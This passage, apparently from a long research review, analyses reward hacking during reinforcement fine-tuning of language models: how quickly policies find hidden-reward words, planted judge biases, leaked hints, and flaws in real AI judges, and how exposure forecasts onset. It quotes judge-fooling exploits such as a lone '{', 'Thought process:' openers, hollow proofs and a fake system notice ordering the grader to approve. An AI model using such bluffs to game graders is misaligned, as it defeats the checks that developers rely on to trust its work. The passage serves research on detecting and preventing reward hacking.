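The second term is the same however much the visible reward varies, so at this stage the visible reward doesn't weaken the push towards the hidden word. The two rewards could still compete in the optimiser, the algorithm that turns gradients into weight changes. Adam, the usual choice, rescales each update, so a strong push from the visible task would leave a smaller share of the update for "silver". *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models* makes the similar point that, even with Adam, prompts whose rewards barely vary contribute little compared with the others. Dividing by the group's standard deviation would have a comparable effect, because variation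 in the visible reward would shrink the advantage from the word.

Li also tried a rule against words containing the letter "v", which should have discouraged the exploit because "silver" breaks it. Li reports that the rule encouraged the exploit instead, and suggests that the visible reward hit a ceiling because so many ordinary words contain a "v". A text that already includes "have" or "very" has failed the rule, so adding "silver" brings no further penalty. Developers who penalize a known exploit would therefore do well to check that honest responses can avoid the penalty.

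*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found the opposite effect in a coding experiment, where easier problems slowed reward hacking and made it less common. Doubling the runs from 400 to 800 steps left the lower rate almost unchanged across several seeds, so the easier problems did not just delay the hacking. The two results are compatible because the rewards are structured differently. A correct program usually earns as much as a cheating one could, so a model that can solve the problem has little to gain from cheating. In Li's runs, a perfect text without "silver" always scored w less than a perfect text with it.

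### System prompts that name the topic

Li next tested whether instructions could slow the exploit. The restrictive system message was "do not write about metals or metallic colors", and the permissive one was "you may optimize for any scoring patterns". A third condition had no system message, and a control run had no hidden reward. Li ran the comparison on the 1-billion-parameter model and a 3-billion-parameter model from the same family.

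| System message | Takeoff step, 1B model | Takeoff step, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 66 |
| Restrictive | 41 | 53 |
| Permissive | 51 | none within 100 steps |

In both models, takeoff came earliest under the restrictive message. Li suggests that naming metals makes related words such as "silver" more likely, and that small models handle the "do not" poorly. Measuring the starting rates would test this without any training. If the log-odds of "silver" grew by 0.22 per step, a lead of 23 steps would require starting odds about 160 times higher under the restrictive message. If they grew by 0.1 per step, the starting odds would need to be about 10 times higher. A few thousand samples under each message should be enough to detect a difference that large, unless "silver" is extremely rare without the message.

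Each setup was run only once, so the results could well be due to chance. If the order of the three messages were random, the same one would still come first in both models a third of the time. The permissive message had inconsistent effects, bringing takeoff forward in the small model and preventing it within 100 steps in the larger one. Li also concludes that the larger model hacks more slowly, but without a system message the difference was only two steps.

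### The peak in reward variance

Li also recorded how much the hidden reward varied within each group of responses. In every run where "silver" took off, this variance peaked within two steps of takeoff, when 34% to 58% of texts contained the word. Li presents this as the mechanism behind the other findings, because groups with more varied rewards give a stronger learning signal.

The variance of a yes-or-no reward is always largest when half the responses earn it. Li defines takeoff as the moment the share of responses containing the word passes one half for good, so the variance peaks near takeoff. The variance changes little near its maximum, already reaching 90% of it when 34% of responses earn the reward, so small random fluctuations can move the peak by a step or two.

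For the same reason, the peak is no use as an early warning. The variance depends only on the word's share, and a developer who could calculate it would already know which word to look for. Changes in other words are more promising, because someone who noticed "iron" and "seven" spreading through forest stories might suspect that something unintended was being rewarded, even without knowing about "Tuesday".

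### Is any exploit too rare?

Li concludes from the six words that no starting rate is low enough to make an exploit safe, and that rarity makes hacking slow but not impossible. The main evidence is "Tuesday", which was in 47.7% of stories at step 100 and still climbing. That figure matches 61 stories in a batch of 128, with a 95% interval of 39% to 56%, so the word was at or very near the halfway mark when the run ended. In this set-up, a developer would have been wrong to dismiss every behaviour below 1% as too rare to matter.

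But 0.16% is not especially rare for an exploit, and the conditions were favourable. The reward for the word was certain, and the forest prompt had no rules for it to compete with. At its starting rate, "Tuesday" would have appeared about 20 times in 12,800 rollouts even if training had had no effect. All the exploits in Lyu and colleagues' unseeded policy were together about 14 times rarer, and they never became common. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* likewise reports that reinforcement learning alone failed to produce hacking in two larger models, Qwen 3 8B and 14B. Longer runs might have changed either result, but a developer has to decide about a run of a particular length.

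Li did not test a starting rate of zero, but *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) did, using an honest task on which the base model never produced a correct answer. None of the four training methods earned a single reward, even though two ran for about five times as long as the others. When the base model started with a success rate of about 20%, it learned the task with all four methods. For honest tasks, Prime Intellect's *End-to-End Training Run* similarly recommends that customers use tasks with a starting reward of roughly 10% to 80%, and calls a task too hard if the model still scores 0% after many attempts.

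Li's claim applies only to behaviours with a nonzero probability, so it allows for this case. But *The Invisible Leash* (2025) distinguishes the outputs a model could in principle produce from those likely to appear in a limited number of samples, and a 100-step run can reinforce only outputs that appear in its samples.

Some evidence also suggests that rare behaviour can fade before it is first rewarded. *Verifier-Induced Support Reshaping in On-Policy Optimization* (2026) found that training on mathematics raised a model's average success at following instructions, but reduced the number of prompts on which repeated sampling produced any success. Training for one goal had made some of the behaviour needed for another too rare to reinforce. Li's forest stories could not show whether an exploit fades this way, because the model had nothing to learn except the hidden word.

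## Planted judge biases and planted hints: what delays discovery besides frequency

Li's six words differed mainly in how often the model already used them. Exploits can also differ in whether they spoil the honest part of an answer, how much reward they earn, and how many steps they take. Two groups planted exploits that vary in these ways and found large differences in how soon models discovered them. But in both experiments, differences in how often the model used each exploit at the start of training could produce the same pattern.

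### A clean judge plus a bonus

For open-ended tasks, developers often have an AI judge score each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that prompt. Such judges usually have several biases at once, so it is hard to tell which one a policy is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, got around this by adding a bias of their own. Their environment, CHERRL, uses the model Qwen3.5-27B as judge twice. The first judge scores the answer against the rubric. The second looks only for one chosen feature and returns a bonus of 1 if it finds it and 0 if it doesn't:

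training reward = clean score + 0.5 × bonus

The group used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on two datasets. HealthBench contains medical questions, and VerInstruct contains instructions with constraints that a judge can check. There were four planted biases:

- The lexical bias favours particular wording, such as "empower" on VerInstruct and closings with "feel free" on HealthBench.
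- The tone bias favours blessings and reassuring closings.
- The self-praise bias favours answers that commend themselves, for instance in a final note that the response meets the user's needs.
- The format bias favours a rigid three-part layout.

The experimenters know which answers earned the bonus, so they can subtract it and see whether the clean score is still improving. The clean score is an imperfect check because it is also part of the reward, so a policy could exploit flaws in the first judge without anyone noticing. Two authors graded answers from 24 evaluation steps by hand, and their scores differed from the judge's by an average of 0.095 on a 0-to-1 scale.

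Training on HealthBench without a planted bias raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but when the judge was biased toward self-praise, chasing that bonus lowered the score to 36.1.

### Dating the onset

Wang and colleagues define onset as the first step at which two signals, each smoothed over five steps, both reach their thresholds. The first signal is the reward gap, the average training reward minus the average clean score. Each bonus adds 0.5, so a gap of 0.10 means that 20% of answers earn the bonus. The second is the share of answers with a training reward of at least 0.99 that use the shortcut. A program counts these by matching text patterns.

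They try all 12 pairs of gap thresholds (0.08, 0.10 and 0.12) and prevalence thresholds (15%, 20%, 25% and 30%). The onset is the most common of the 12 dates, or the earlier one in a tie, and the interval runs from the earliest date to the latest. Even the loosest pair requires 16% of all answers to earn the bonus, a point reached later than the 5-point rise in Lyu and colleagues' rule and earlier than the majority in Deng and colleagues' rule.

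The second signal is easier to satisfy than it looks, because the program counts the shortcut among high-scoring answers, where it is over-represented. An answer with the bonus needs a clean score of only 0.49 to count as high-scoring, while an answer without it needs 0.99.

Someone who didn't know the bias could still have dated most of these onsets fairly well. The group built an AI agent that sees the prompts, rubrics, answers and total rewards in the training logs, but not the bonus. The better of its two versions put the onset inside the interval in four of six runs and missed by five and six steps in the other two.

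### Six onsets and an odds ratio

| Dataset | Planted bias | Onset (step) | Range over the 12 threshold pairs | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Lexical | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |
| VerInstruct | Tone | none | – | – |
| HealthBench | Tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench | Lexical | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
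| HealthBench | Self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| HealthBench | Format | none | – | – |

The six ranges don't overlap, so the order of the onsets doesn't depend on the thresholds. But the ranges don't measure how much the onsets would vary between training runs, and Wang and colleagues report no repeated runs.

Their explanation for the order is that a policy finds a bias sooner if the favoured feature tends to appear in good answers. To measure this, they take the first 60 steps, before any onset, and count an answer as successful if its clean score is above 0.5. The odds of a feature are the probability that an answer has it divided by the probability that it doesn't, and

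odds ratio = odds of the feature in successful answers ÷ odds of the feature in unsuccessful answers

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 400 of them successful, and self-praise appears in 8 of the successes and 22 of the failures. The odds of self-praise are 8 ÷ 392 = 0.0204 among the successes and 22 ÷ 578 = 0.0381 among the failures, which gives an odds ratio of 0.54, close to the measured values. A ratio of 1 would mean self-praise is equally common in successes and failures.

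The odds ratio doesn't measure how common the feature is. If self-praise appeared in 80 of the successes and 191 of the failures, the ratio would still be 0.54, but 27% of answers would contain self-praise instead of 3%.

According to Wang and colleagues, a policy encounters a high-ratio bias as it learns to answer well, but takes more steps to find a low-ratio bias because it has to move away from answers that succeed. Their benchmark results are at least consistent with such a conflict, because self-praise had the lowest ratio on each dataset and reduced the model's performance on the related benchmark the most.

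### Does the odds ratio explain the delays?

The six onsets follow the predicted order fairly closely. In 13 of the 15 pairs of runs, the run with the lower odds ratio has the later onset. A random ordering would match at least 13 pairs only about one time in 36. But much of that agreement comes from the two self-praise runs, which share the same bias and so are hardly independent. Among the other four runs, four of the six pairs fit the prediction, and a random ordering would average three.

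The effect also looks too small to explain the delays. In the example above, 27% of the answers with self-praise succeed, compared with 40% of the others. Even if every success scored 1 and every failure 0, self-praise would lower the clean score by about 0.14 on average, while the bonus would add 0.5. The net gain would be 0.36, compared with 0.5 at an odds ratio of 1. If growth is proportional to that gain, the delay should be about 40% longer. But the self-praise onset came four times as late as the lexical onset on VerInstruct, and almost seven times as late as the tone onset on HealthBench.

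Another problem is that the ratio pools answers to different prompts, while GRPO compares answers to the same prompt. A model might praise itself mostly on prompts where all its answers are poor. The odds ratio would then be well below 1, but self-praise would carry no penalty within any group, and the update would reinforce it as strongly as any other bias. Calculating the odds ratio within prompts would test the argument more fairly.

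The starting rate is the obvious alternative explanation, but Wang and colleagues don't report it for any of the eight settings. They attribute the lack of an onset in two settings to rarity, because polite closings are uncommon in instruction-following answers and rigid layouts are uncommon in medical ones. If rarity can prevent an onset within a run, it can presumably delay one too. An assistant model probably offers further help at the end of an answer much more often than it praises what it has just written, so the features with low odds ratios may have been the rarer ones.

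Under plain gradient ascent, a difference of about four times in starting rates would be enough to explain the whole gap in discovery time between the lexical and self-praise biases on VerInstruct. Under steady growth, the difference would have to be far larger.

Early growth seems to have been slow both in the lexical run on HealthBench and for Li's rarer words. In the HealthBench run, the shortcut's prevalence rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. If it had spread at that rate from the start, it would have begun in about one answer in 40,000, too rare to give a meaningful odds ratio over the first few dozen steps. So the shortcut was probably more common than that at first and spread more slowly early on.

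The environment is public, so anyone could check the starting rates by counting the four features in a few thousand answers from the untrained model. Calculating odds ratios for the two settings without an onset would also help, since these should be low if the argument is right.

### Changing the size of the bonus

Wang and colleagues repeated two of the settings with a smaller and a larger bonus. These runs provide a second test of the odds ratio.

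| Bonus | Format on VerInstruct: onset | Odds ratio | Lexical on HealthBench: onset | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 316 | 0.88 | 133 | 0.79 |
| 0.5 | 301 | 0.86 | 91 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 262 | 0.95 | 70 | 0.87 |

The format bias has the lower odds ratio only at a bonus of 0.5, the value in the main experiment. It should have the lower ratio in every row, because its onset is always much later. If the ratio covers the first 30 steps instead of the first 60, the format bias has the higher ratio in all three rows. The ratio for a single bias also varies by about 0.1 between rows, although the policy starts out the same each time. A difference as small as the one between 0.86 and 0.91 is therefore weak support for the argument.

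A larger bonus made the lexical exploit spread earlier. Its prevalence reached 20% at step 139 with a bonus of 0.3, at step 93 with 0.5 and at step 80 with 1.0. Raising the bonus from 0.3 to 0.5 shortened the delay by a third, but doubling it to 1.0 shortened the delay by only another 14%.

Standard GRPO would produce diminishing returns like these because it divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, which the bonus increases. In a group of eight answers whose clean scores have a standard deviation of 0.2, an average answer that alone receives the bonus has an advantage of about 1.2 with a bonus of 0.3, 1.6 with 0.5 and 2.2 with 1.0. No bonus could push its advantage above 2.5. Shrinking an exploitable bonus will therefore delay discovery more if the bonus was already small compared with the normal variation in scores.

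In the format run, more than tripling the reward for the three-part layout surprisingly had almost no effect on how fast it spread. The layout reached a prevalence of 20% at steps 171, 171 and 169 under the three bonuses, and 30% at steps 311, 311 and 312. Perhaps the policy was drifting towards three-part answers anyway, maybe because the clean judge scored them higher. In that case, the onset at step 301 would partly reflect an ordinary change of style. Training with no bonus and counting three-part answers would show whether this happened. The onset did fall from step 316 to 262 as the bonus grew, but in both of those runs the strictest threshold pairs gave dates beyond step 360, so the difference is small compared with the uncertainty of the rule.

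### Discovering a bias and exploiting it

Wang and colleagues distinguish discoverability, which they measure by the onset, from exploitability, which is how fast the policy amplifies the behaviour afterwards. Of the six runs with an onset, all except the one with the format bias saw the shortcut's incidence rise by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset.

To find out why, the group asked Qwen3-4B directly to produce each feature and had the second judge check the results. In 300 trials per bias, the model succeeded 100% of the time with the lexical feature, 98.67% with tone, 95% with self-praise and 66% with format. The group concludes that a feature that is hard for the model to produce is harder to exploit, even after the model has discovered it.

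This is plausible, and it matches the role of the acceptance rate in the earlier arithmetic. If the policy tried for the three-part layout in every answer and succeeded 66% of the time, it would earn an average bonus of 0.33, compared with 0.475 for self-praise. But the conclusion depends on one bias in one setting, where the size of the reward also seemed to make no difference.

The same figures show that a policy's ability to produce a feature on request is a poor predictor of when it will discover that feature. The model produced self-praise 95% of the time when asked, yet self-praise had the latest onset on both datasets. The tone feature was almost as easy to produce as the lexical one, but the policy never adopted it on VerInstruct. How often the model produces a feature without being asked would be a better predictor of onset.

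### Leaked answers behind a calculation

In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025) varied the difficulty of the exploit. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics problems with the correct answer leaked in the prompt. In the simplest version, the prompt stated the answer outright. In three others, the model had to work it out in one, two or three computations, so a hint might read "3x3+3" instead of "12".

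With the direct hint, the reward came close to its maximum within a few training steps. Each extra computation slowed the rise, but all four versions reached a reward near 1 within the 37 steps compared. Wang, Joshi and colleagues show the delays as reward curves but don't report how many steps each computation added.

These are large steps. The settings for the group's mathematics runs list a batch size of 1,024 and five responses per problem. If the batch size is the number of problems, each step produces 5,120 responses and 37 steps produce about 189,000, about two and a half times as many as one of Lyu and colleagues' full runs. "A few steps" may therefore mean well over 10,000 responses.

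According to the group, a model hacks when the loophole is easier to exploit than the task is to solve. This fits the earlier condition that f must be higher than q. The condition also holds for RLOO, the method in the group's main runs, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the other responses to the same problem. A hint that always leads to the right answer has an f of 1, so using it succeeds more often than honest work on any problem the model sometimes gets wrong.

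The explanation accounts less well for the timing. A model of this size can work out 3 × 3 + 3 almost every time, so one or two simple computations should hardly lower f. The slower rise must then come mostly from something else, again most likely the starting rate. A model may be much more likely to copy an answer it can see than to evaluate an unexplained expression and trust the result, though the reward curves alone can't show this.

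Wang, Joshi and colleagues already have a test that could measure the starting rates, meaning how often the untrained model uses the hint at each of the four levels of complexity. They label trained models' responses by replacing the hint with a wrong one and checking whether the model now fails. The starting rates could be estimated by giving the untrained model wrong hints at each level and counting how often its answer matches the hint. If the rates fell as the hints became more complex, complexity would be one more way of making an exploit rare, and frequency would already account for its effect. Equal rates would point to a separate effect of difficulty.

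The loopholes that the model learned fastest were also the hardest to catch. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read the trained models' reasoning to look for cheating. It flagged 65% of the hacks that used a direct hint, but 90%, 93% and 96% of those that needed one, two and three computations. A model that has to calculate the leaked answer tends to write down the calculation, while one that only copies the answer can surround it with ordinary-looking reasoning.

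## Flaws in real AI judges: predicting which is exploited first, and when

Neither of those experiments recorded how often the untrained policy produced each exploit, so different starting rates could explain both results. Lyu and colleagues measured how often the policy produced each exploit before training and how often the judge accepted it, and they recorded which exploit they expected the policy to adopt first. The judges' flaws were real, but the group planted the policy's habit of producing the exploits.

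The exploits came from two accidents already described. The lone "{" and the gibberish came from *From Accuracy to Robustness*, which also reports that exploitation occurred again, after about 400 iterations, on a second set of mathematics problems. Openers such as "Thought process:" came from Zhao and colleagues.

*From Accuracy to Robustness* tested 13 kinds of bluff on 471 problems. The judge that the policy had fooled accepted symbols like "{" 29.5% of the time. The model it was fine-tuned from accepted them almost as often, at 23.6%, yet the policy never exploited that model. The researchers suspected that the policy was too weak to find the flaw. Knowing that a judge had a flaw was evidently not enough to predict whether a policy would exploit it.

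### Auditing the judge and sampling the policy

Lyu and colleagues used 14 kinds of exploit, all empty or bluffing answers with no mathematics. Besides "{" and "Thought process:", three matter for the results below. The claim of authority is a statement that "advanced algorithms" have confirmed the answer. The hollow proof is a statement that the answer is correct and follows from theorems, with no theorems included. The fake notice is text written to look like a system message, with an order for the grader to approve.

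To measure a judge's acceptance rates, the group submitted one fixed string of each kind as the answer to the same 471 problems. The judge saw the correct answer next to the string, as it later would in training. The group tested single strings because training reinforces the particular strings a policy produces, and a string's acceptance rate could differ from the average for its kind by up to 67 percentage points.

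The seven judges varied widely in how often they accepted the strings. xVerify-0.5B-I, a small model trained to output only a verdict, accepted each string on at most 0.4% of the problems, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct accepted "{" on 69% and "Thought process:" on 86%. Newer judges can still have the flaw. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted "{" on 84.7% of the problems but rarely accepted any other string. The group didn't train against Qwen3.8-27B, another 2026 model, because it accepted each string on at most 1.5% of the problems.

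The group fine-tuned the policy, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and sampled 16 responses to each of 250 problems before any reinforcement learning. A program then counted the exploits in these 4,000 responses, which were about 5% as many as the rollouts in a full training run. If an exploit never appeared, its true rate was below 0.075% with 95% confidence, and its exposure was at most 0.19 rewarded exploits per step.

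### Seeding in rotation

The policy's natural exploit rates were too low for this experiment, so the group fine-tuned it on 2,000 of its own correct answers, some of which they had replaced with exploit strings. They randomly divided the 14 exploits into three sets and prepared three starting policies. The table gives the share of examples each exploit replaced.

| Group | Policy 0 | Policy 1 | Policy 2 |
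|---|---|---|---|
| A (five exploits, including the hollow proof) | 0.3% | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| B (five exploits, including "Thought process:") | 1.2% | 4.0% | 0.3% |
| C (four exploits, including "{") | 4.0% | 0.3% | 1.2% |

This arrangement is a Latin square, in which every group receives every dose once and every policy contains all three doses. It separates the two factors in exposure. If each policy reproduced its seeded share exactly, "{" would have an exposure against the Qwen3.6 judge of about 8.7 with policy 0, 0.65 with policy 1 and 2.6 with policy 2, even though the judge's acceptance rate stays the same. However, the starting point is unnatural, because exploits made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning examples.

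The group trained each of the three policies against four core judges, once on hard problems and once on easy ones, for 24 runs. A problem counted as hard if the original policy had solved it once or twice in eight attempts, and as easy if it had solved it five to seven times. Nine more runs on hard problems used three held-out judges, and three more used unseeded policies, for a total of 36 main runs.

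Every 10 steps, the policy answered 100 separate problems twice. For each exploit, the researchers measured the share of outputs that contained it, were wrong and still passed the judge. They applied their 5-point rule to that share and dated onset to the first of the rule's two evaluations.

### Which exploit came first

Exploitation set in during 12 of the 36 main runs. In all 12, the first exploit to reach onset was the one with the highest exposure. The exploit that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of these runs, and the one that the policy produced most often came first in 2. In 5 runs, the first exploit was neither the most often accepted nor the most often produced.

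Lyu and colleagues also measured how well each score separates exploits that reach onset from those that don't. They used the AUROC, which is the probability that a randomly chosen exploit that reaches onset has a higher score than a randomly chosen one that doesn't. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 24 core runs, with 14 exploits each, provide 336 cases, nine of which reached onset.

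| Score recorded before training | AUROC in the core runs | First exploit identified, out of 12 main runs |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 0.974 | 12 |
| Acceptance rate | 0.937 | 6 |
| Starting rate | 0.847 | 2 |
| Judge's inaccuracy on ordinary answers | 0.379 | – |

Acceptance rate scores well on AUROC partly because many of the 336 cases are easy to rule out. For instance, the 84 cases that involve xVerify have acceptance rates near zero. A developer who already knows that a judge accepts several exploits has the harder task of choosing among them, and the difference on that task is 12 correct choices against 6.

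The prediction in the last row of the table did worse than guessing. Lyu and colleagues expected less accurate judges to be easier to exploit, but the judge fine-tuned in *From Accuracy to Robustness* graded 97.9% of ordinary answers correctly and was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was fine-tuned from was right 93.3% of the time and was exploited in one.

Exposure explains this difference without assuming that the policy was too weak. The fine-tuned judge accepted "{" on 63% of the audit problems and "Thought process:" on 61%, compared with 13% and 37% for the original model. Both judges were paired with the same three starting policies. With the original model as judge, only one of these policies had an exploit with an exposure above 1.92, the lowest value that led to an onset in any of the main runs. That policy's run was the only one of the three with exploitation.

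Fine-tuning may not be the only reason for the gap in acceptance. Only the fine-tuned judge's prompt included the question, and Zhao and colleagues found that judges are considerably harder to fool without it. This doesn't affect the forecast, because the audit used the same prompts as training.

The data show that both factors matter, but not that they need exactly equal weight. The score still picks out all 12 first exploits if the starting rate is raised to any power between 0.46 and 1.66 before it is multiplied by the acceptance rate.

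The seeding doses give more direct evidence that the starting rate matters. Across the core runs, none of the 112 cases seeded at 0.3% reached onset, compared with 2 of 112 at 1.2% and 7 of 112 at 4.0%. The trend was not quite significant at the 5% level (p = 0.056), and all nine onsets involved the same four exploits.

The pattern carried over to the held-out judges. A top-exposure threshold of 1.92, set on the core runs, correctly predicted whether a run would have an onset in eight of nine cases. The exception was a run with a top exposure of 2.74 and no exploitation. The highest-exposure exploit came first in all five held-out runs with an onset, while the most accepted exploit came first in three.

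The 12 runs with an onset are not fully independent, because they started from only three policies. Runs that start from the same policy share its starting rates, including any quirks from its fine-tuning.

### Two exploits at a time

Lyu and colleagues addressed this weakness, and the heavy seeding, in six further runs. Each began from its own starting policy, and exploits replaced only 3% to 3.8% of the fine-tuning examples. Each mixture contained only two exploits, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler rules gave different predictions. The table lists each exploit's starting rate, acceptance rate and exposure.

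| Judge | Reached onset first | Other seeded exploit | Forecast step (90% window) | Onset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 2.13%, 61%, 3.33 | Hollow proof: 0.59%, 90%, 1.35 | 82 (44–153) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Claim of authority: 2.16%, 61%, 3.37 | Hollow proof: 0.39%, 90%, 0.89 | 81 (43–151) | 50 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.46%, 69%, 4.33 | "Thought process:": 0.66%, 86%, 1.46 | 62 (33–117) | 40 |
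| Qwen2.5-7B | "{": 2.58%, 69%, 4.55 | "Thought process:": 0.56%, 86%, 1.24 | 59 (32–111) | 40 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hollow proof: 1.40%, 90%, 3.23 | Fake notice: 1.87%, 30%, 1.43 | 84 (45–158) | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Hollow proof: 1.59%, 90%, 3.66 | Fake notice: 2.02%, 30%, 1.55 | 74 (40–139) | 50 |

The exploit with the higher exposure came first in every run. In the first four runs, the judge accepted the other exploit more often, so a forecast based on acceptance alone would have been wrong. In the last two, the policy started out producing the other exploit more often, so a forecast based on starting rates alone would have been wrong. With the same judge, the hollow proof came after the claim of authority when hollow proofs were rare, and before the fake notice when they were common.

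All six forecasts were correct partly because of how the group chose the contests. They trained a starting policy only if its leading exploit had an exposure of at least 2.5 and led the runner-up by at least 30%. The actual leads were all more than twofold. They abandoned another pairing before training because the sampled starting rates didn't show clearly which exploit was ahead. The runs show that exposure predicts correctly when one exploit is clearly ahead, but not how often exploits in an ordinary training run would be that far apart.

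### Removing a flaw

A developer who reads an audit might fix the judge's worst flaw and then continue training. To simulate this, Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a program that rejected one exploit outright. They recorded forecasts before repeating the runs.

In two of the repeats, the exploit that the judge accepted most often was blocked. This did not change the policy's first exploit, which was again the one with the highest exposure.

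In the other two repeats, they blocked the exploit that had originally come first. Against one judge, the exploit with the second-highest exposure then came first, as forecast. The forecast for the other repeat was the only wrong one in the study. The fake notice had the highest remaining exposure, but its share stayed flat, and the claim of authority, third on the list with an exposure of 2.04, came first. The judge accepted the fake notice on 30% of problems and the policy's average response on 26%. An exploit accepted only slightly more often than the average response has almost no advantage, however often it is rewarded.

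Blocking the original leading exploit delayed onset by only 10 steps in one run and 20 in the other, because another exploit was nearly as exposed. When a judge has many flaws, the exposure of the second and third exploits determines how much a repair delays onset.

A toy experiment suggests that the choice of which checker errors to repair matters, as well as the number repaired. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, trained a very small network on single-digit multiplication with a checker that accepted certain wrong answers. Two repairs that removed the same number of checker errors led to true accuracies that differed by up to 38 points. The network shares its weights across problems, so rewarding a wrong answer on one problem makes the same answer likelier on others. Wherever the checker rejects that answer, training makes it less likely again. Repairs helped most when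 they stopped the checker from accepting wrong answers that the network already repeated across many problems.

### Takeovers by a second exploit

A later exploit sometimes replaces the first one. In four of the two-exploit runs, the judge preferred the exploit other than the first. In three of those four, that exploit reached onset 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first and had replaced it by step 300. Two main runs and one of the runs with a blocked exploit also had a second onset. In all six cases, the judge accepted the later exploit more often than the earlier one.

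This happens because training scores each response relative to the others in its group. When most responses in each group use the claim of authority, about 61% of the group passes, so another such claim has an expected advantage of roughly zero. A hollow proof passes 90% of the time, so its expected advantage is (0.90 − 0.61) ÷ √(0.61 × 0.39), or about 0.6. The policy therefore shifts towards the hollow proof if it still produces any. When the hollow proof came first, the claim of authority had no such advantage, because the judge accepted it less often.

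Exposure at step 0 predicts these later events poorly. In the table's second run, the hollow proof started with an exposure of 0.89, well below the 1.92 that had seemed necessary for exploitation. The timing formula that Lyu and colleagues fitted to first onsets puts its onset at about step 320, but the actual onset was at step 70. Both bluffs assert that the answer is correct instead of working it out, so rewards for one may have made the other more common. A developer who dismisses a flaw because its exposure is low is therefore assuming that no other exploit will take hold first.

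### Only on hard problems

The core runs form 12 pairs, and the two runs in each pair differ only in whether the problems were hard or easy. Exploitation began on the hard problems in seven pairs. It never began on the easy problems, although the timing formula predicts that the exploit with the highest exposure would begin there at about step 28.

In the first 10 steps, the judges accepted 14.7% of the exploits on both the easy and the hard problems. The two sets differed in how often honest responses passed, as in the earlier arithmetic. Honest responses passed so often on easy problems that a rewarded response had an advantage of only 0.7 to 0.8 early in training, compared with 1.7 to 2.0 on hard ones. The score that Lyu and colleagues built from the expected advantage accounts for this. Its AUROC on the core runs was 0.993, compared with 0.974 for exposure, mostly because it ranked the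 easy-problem exploits lower.

The different sources of the two sets remain a possible explanation. Most of the hard problems came from a collection called DeepScaleR and a minority from one called MATH. But when applied only to the MATH problems in the hard set, the onset rule finds 13 of the 14 main-run onsets, at nearly the same steps. Exploitation was therefore not confined to one source, although the group never ran the cleaner test of training on hard and easy problems from a single source.

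Separate experiments also show that an exploit has to earn more reward than the policy's ordinary responses. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026) studied checkers that consistently misgrade outputs with a particular property. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers* (2026), reports that rewarding any response containing "python" cut the policy's success rate to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. Rewarding the opener "Certainly" left it at 64.3%. When the checker rewarded a trigger only half the time, the trigger's advantage was too small for the policy to exploit it. Across these tasks, the damage tracked the product of a trigger's advantage and its initial frequency, which is essentially the improved score of Lyu and colleagues.

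Li and colleagues derive a similar threshold for their multiplication network. Under simplifying assumptions, a wrong answer that recurs across problems becomes more common if the share of problems on which the checker accepts it exceeds the policy's overall pass rate. In their experiments, exploitation did end higher when the checker accepted the same wrong answer on more problems, but whether it rose above its starting level depended on the learning rate. The threshold rises as the policy solves more problems, so an exploit that became more common early in training can later become less common.

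### Forecasting the step

For the 12 first onsets in the main runs, Lyu and colleagues fitted the formula

ln(onset step) = 5.64 − 1.03 × ln(exposure)

In the first two-exploit run, the claim of authority had an exposure of 3.33. Its natural logarithm is 1.20, so the right-hand side is 5.64 − 1.24 = 4.40, giving a forecast of step 82. The main runs scattered around the fitted line with a standard deviation of 0.38 in the logarithm, so the 90% window is the forecast divided or multiplied by about 1.9, here step 44 to step 153. The actual onset was step 60.

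A slope of almost exactly −1 means that exposure multiplied by the onset step is nearly constant, at about 280. This is what one would see if an exploit took hold after about 280 rewards at the initial rate. The actual counts before onset were higher because rewards came faster as the exploit spread.

The group recorded ten such forecasts before training, six for the two-exploit runs and four for the runs with a blocked exploit. Nine were right to within the 90% window, and the other named the wrong exploit. Each correct forecast is a modest achievement, since the upper end of a window is about 3.5 times the lower end. A developer told to expect exploitation between steps 44 and 153 knows to check early and often, but couldn't safely plan to stop at step 80.

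All six onsets in the two-exploit runs came early, at 62% to 73% of the forecast step. If early and late errors were equally likely, six in the same direction would happen about one time in 32. The formula should already tend to forecast onset too early, because the fit leaves out the nine seeded hard-problem runs that never reached onset. Weaker competition between exploits is a plausible reason for the error. In the main runs, 14 seeded exploits shared the outputs, while in these runs the leading exploit competed with only one other. It was rewarded at 2.1 to 3.4 times its initial rate, compared with 1.2 to 2.6 times in the main runs. An ordinary policy with few exploits may resemble the two-exploit runs, and its developer would then have less time than the formula predicts.

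### Which delay law fits

The slope of −1 is weaker evidence than it looks for the idea that an exploit needs a fixed number of rewards, rather than growing steadily in log-odds. Over the range these runs cover, the two laws predict more similar slopes than they do for rare exploits. A rise of 5 percentage points is a much larger relative increase from 1% than from 4%, so even steady growth in the log-odds gives an average slope of about −0.55 between those starting rates, at a fixed acceptance rate. If the log-odds instead grow in proportion to the exploit's current share, the slope is about −1.3.

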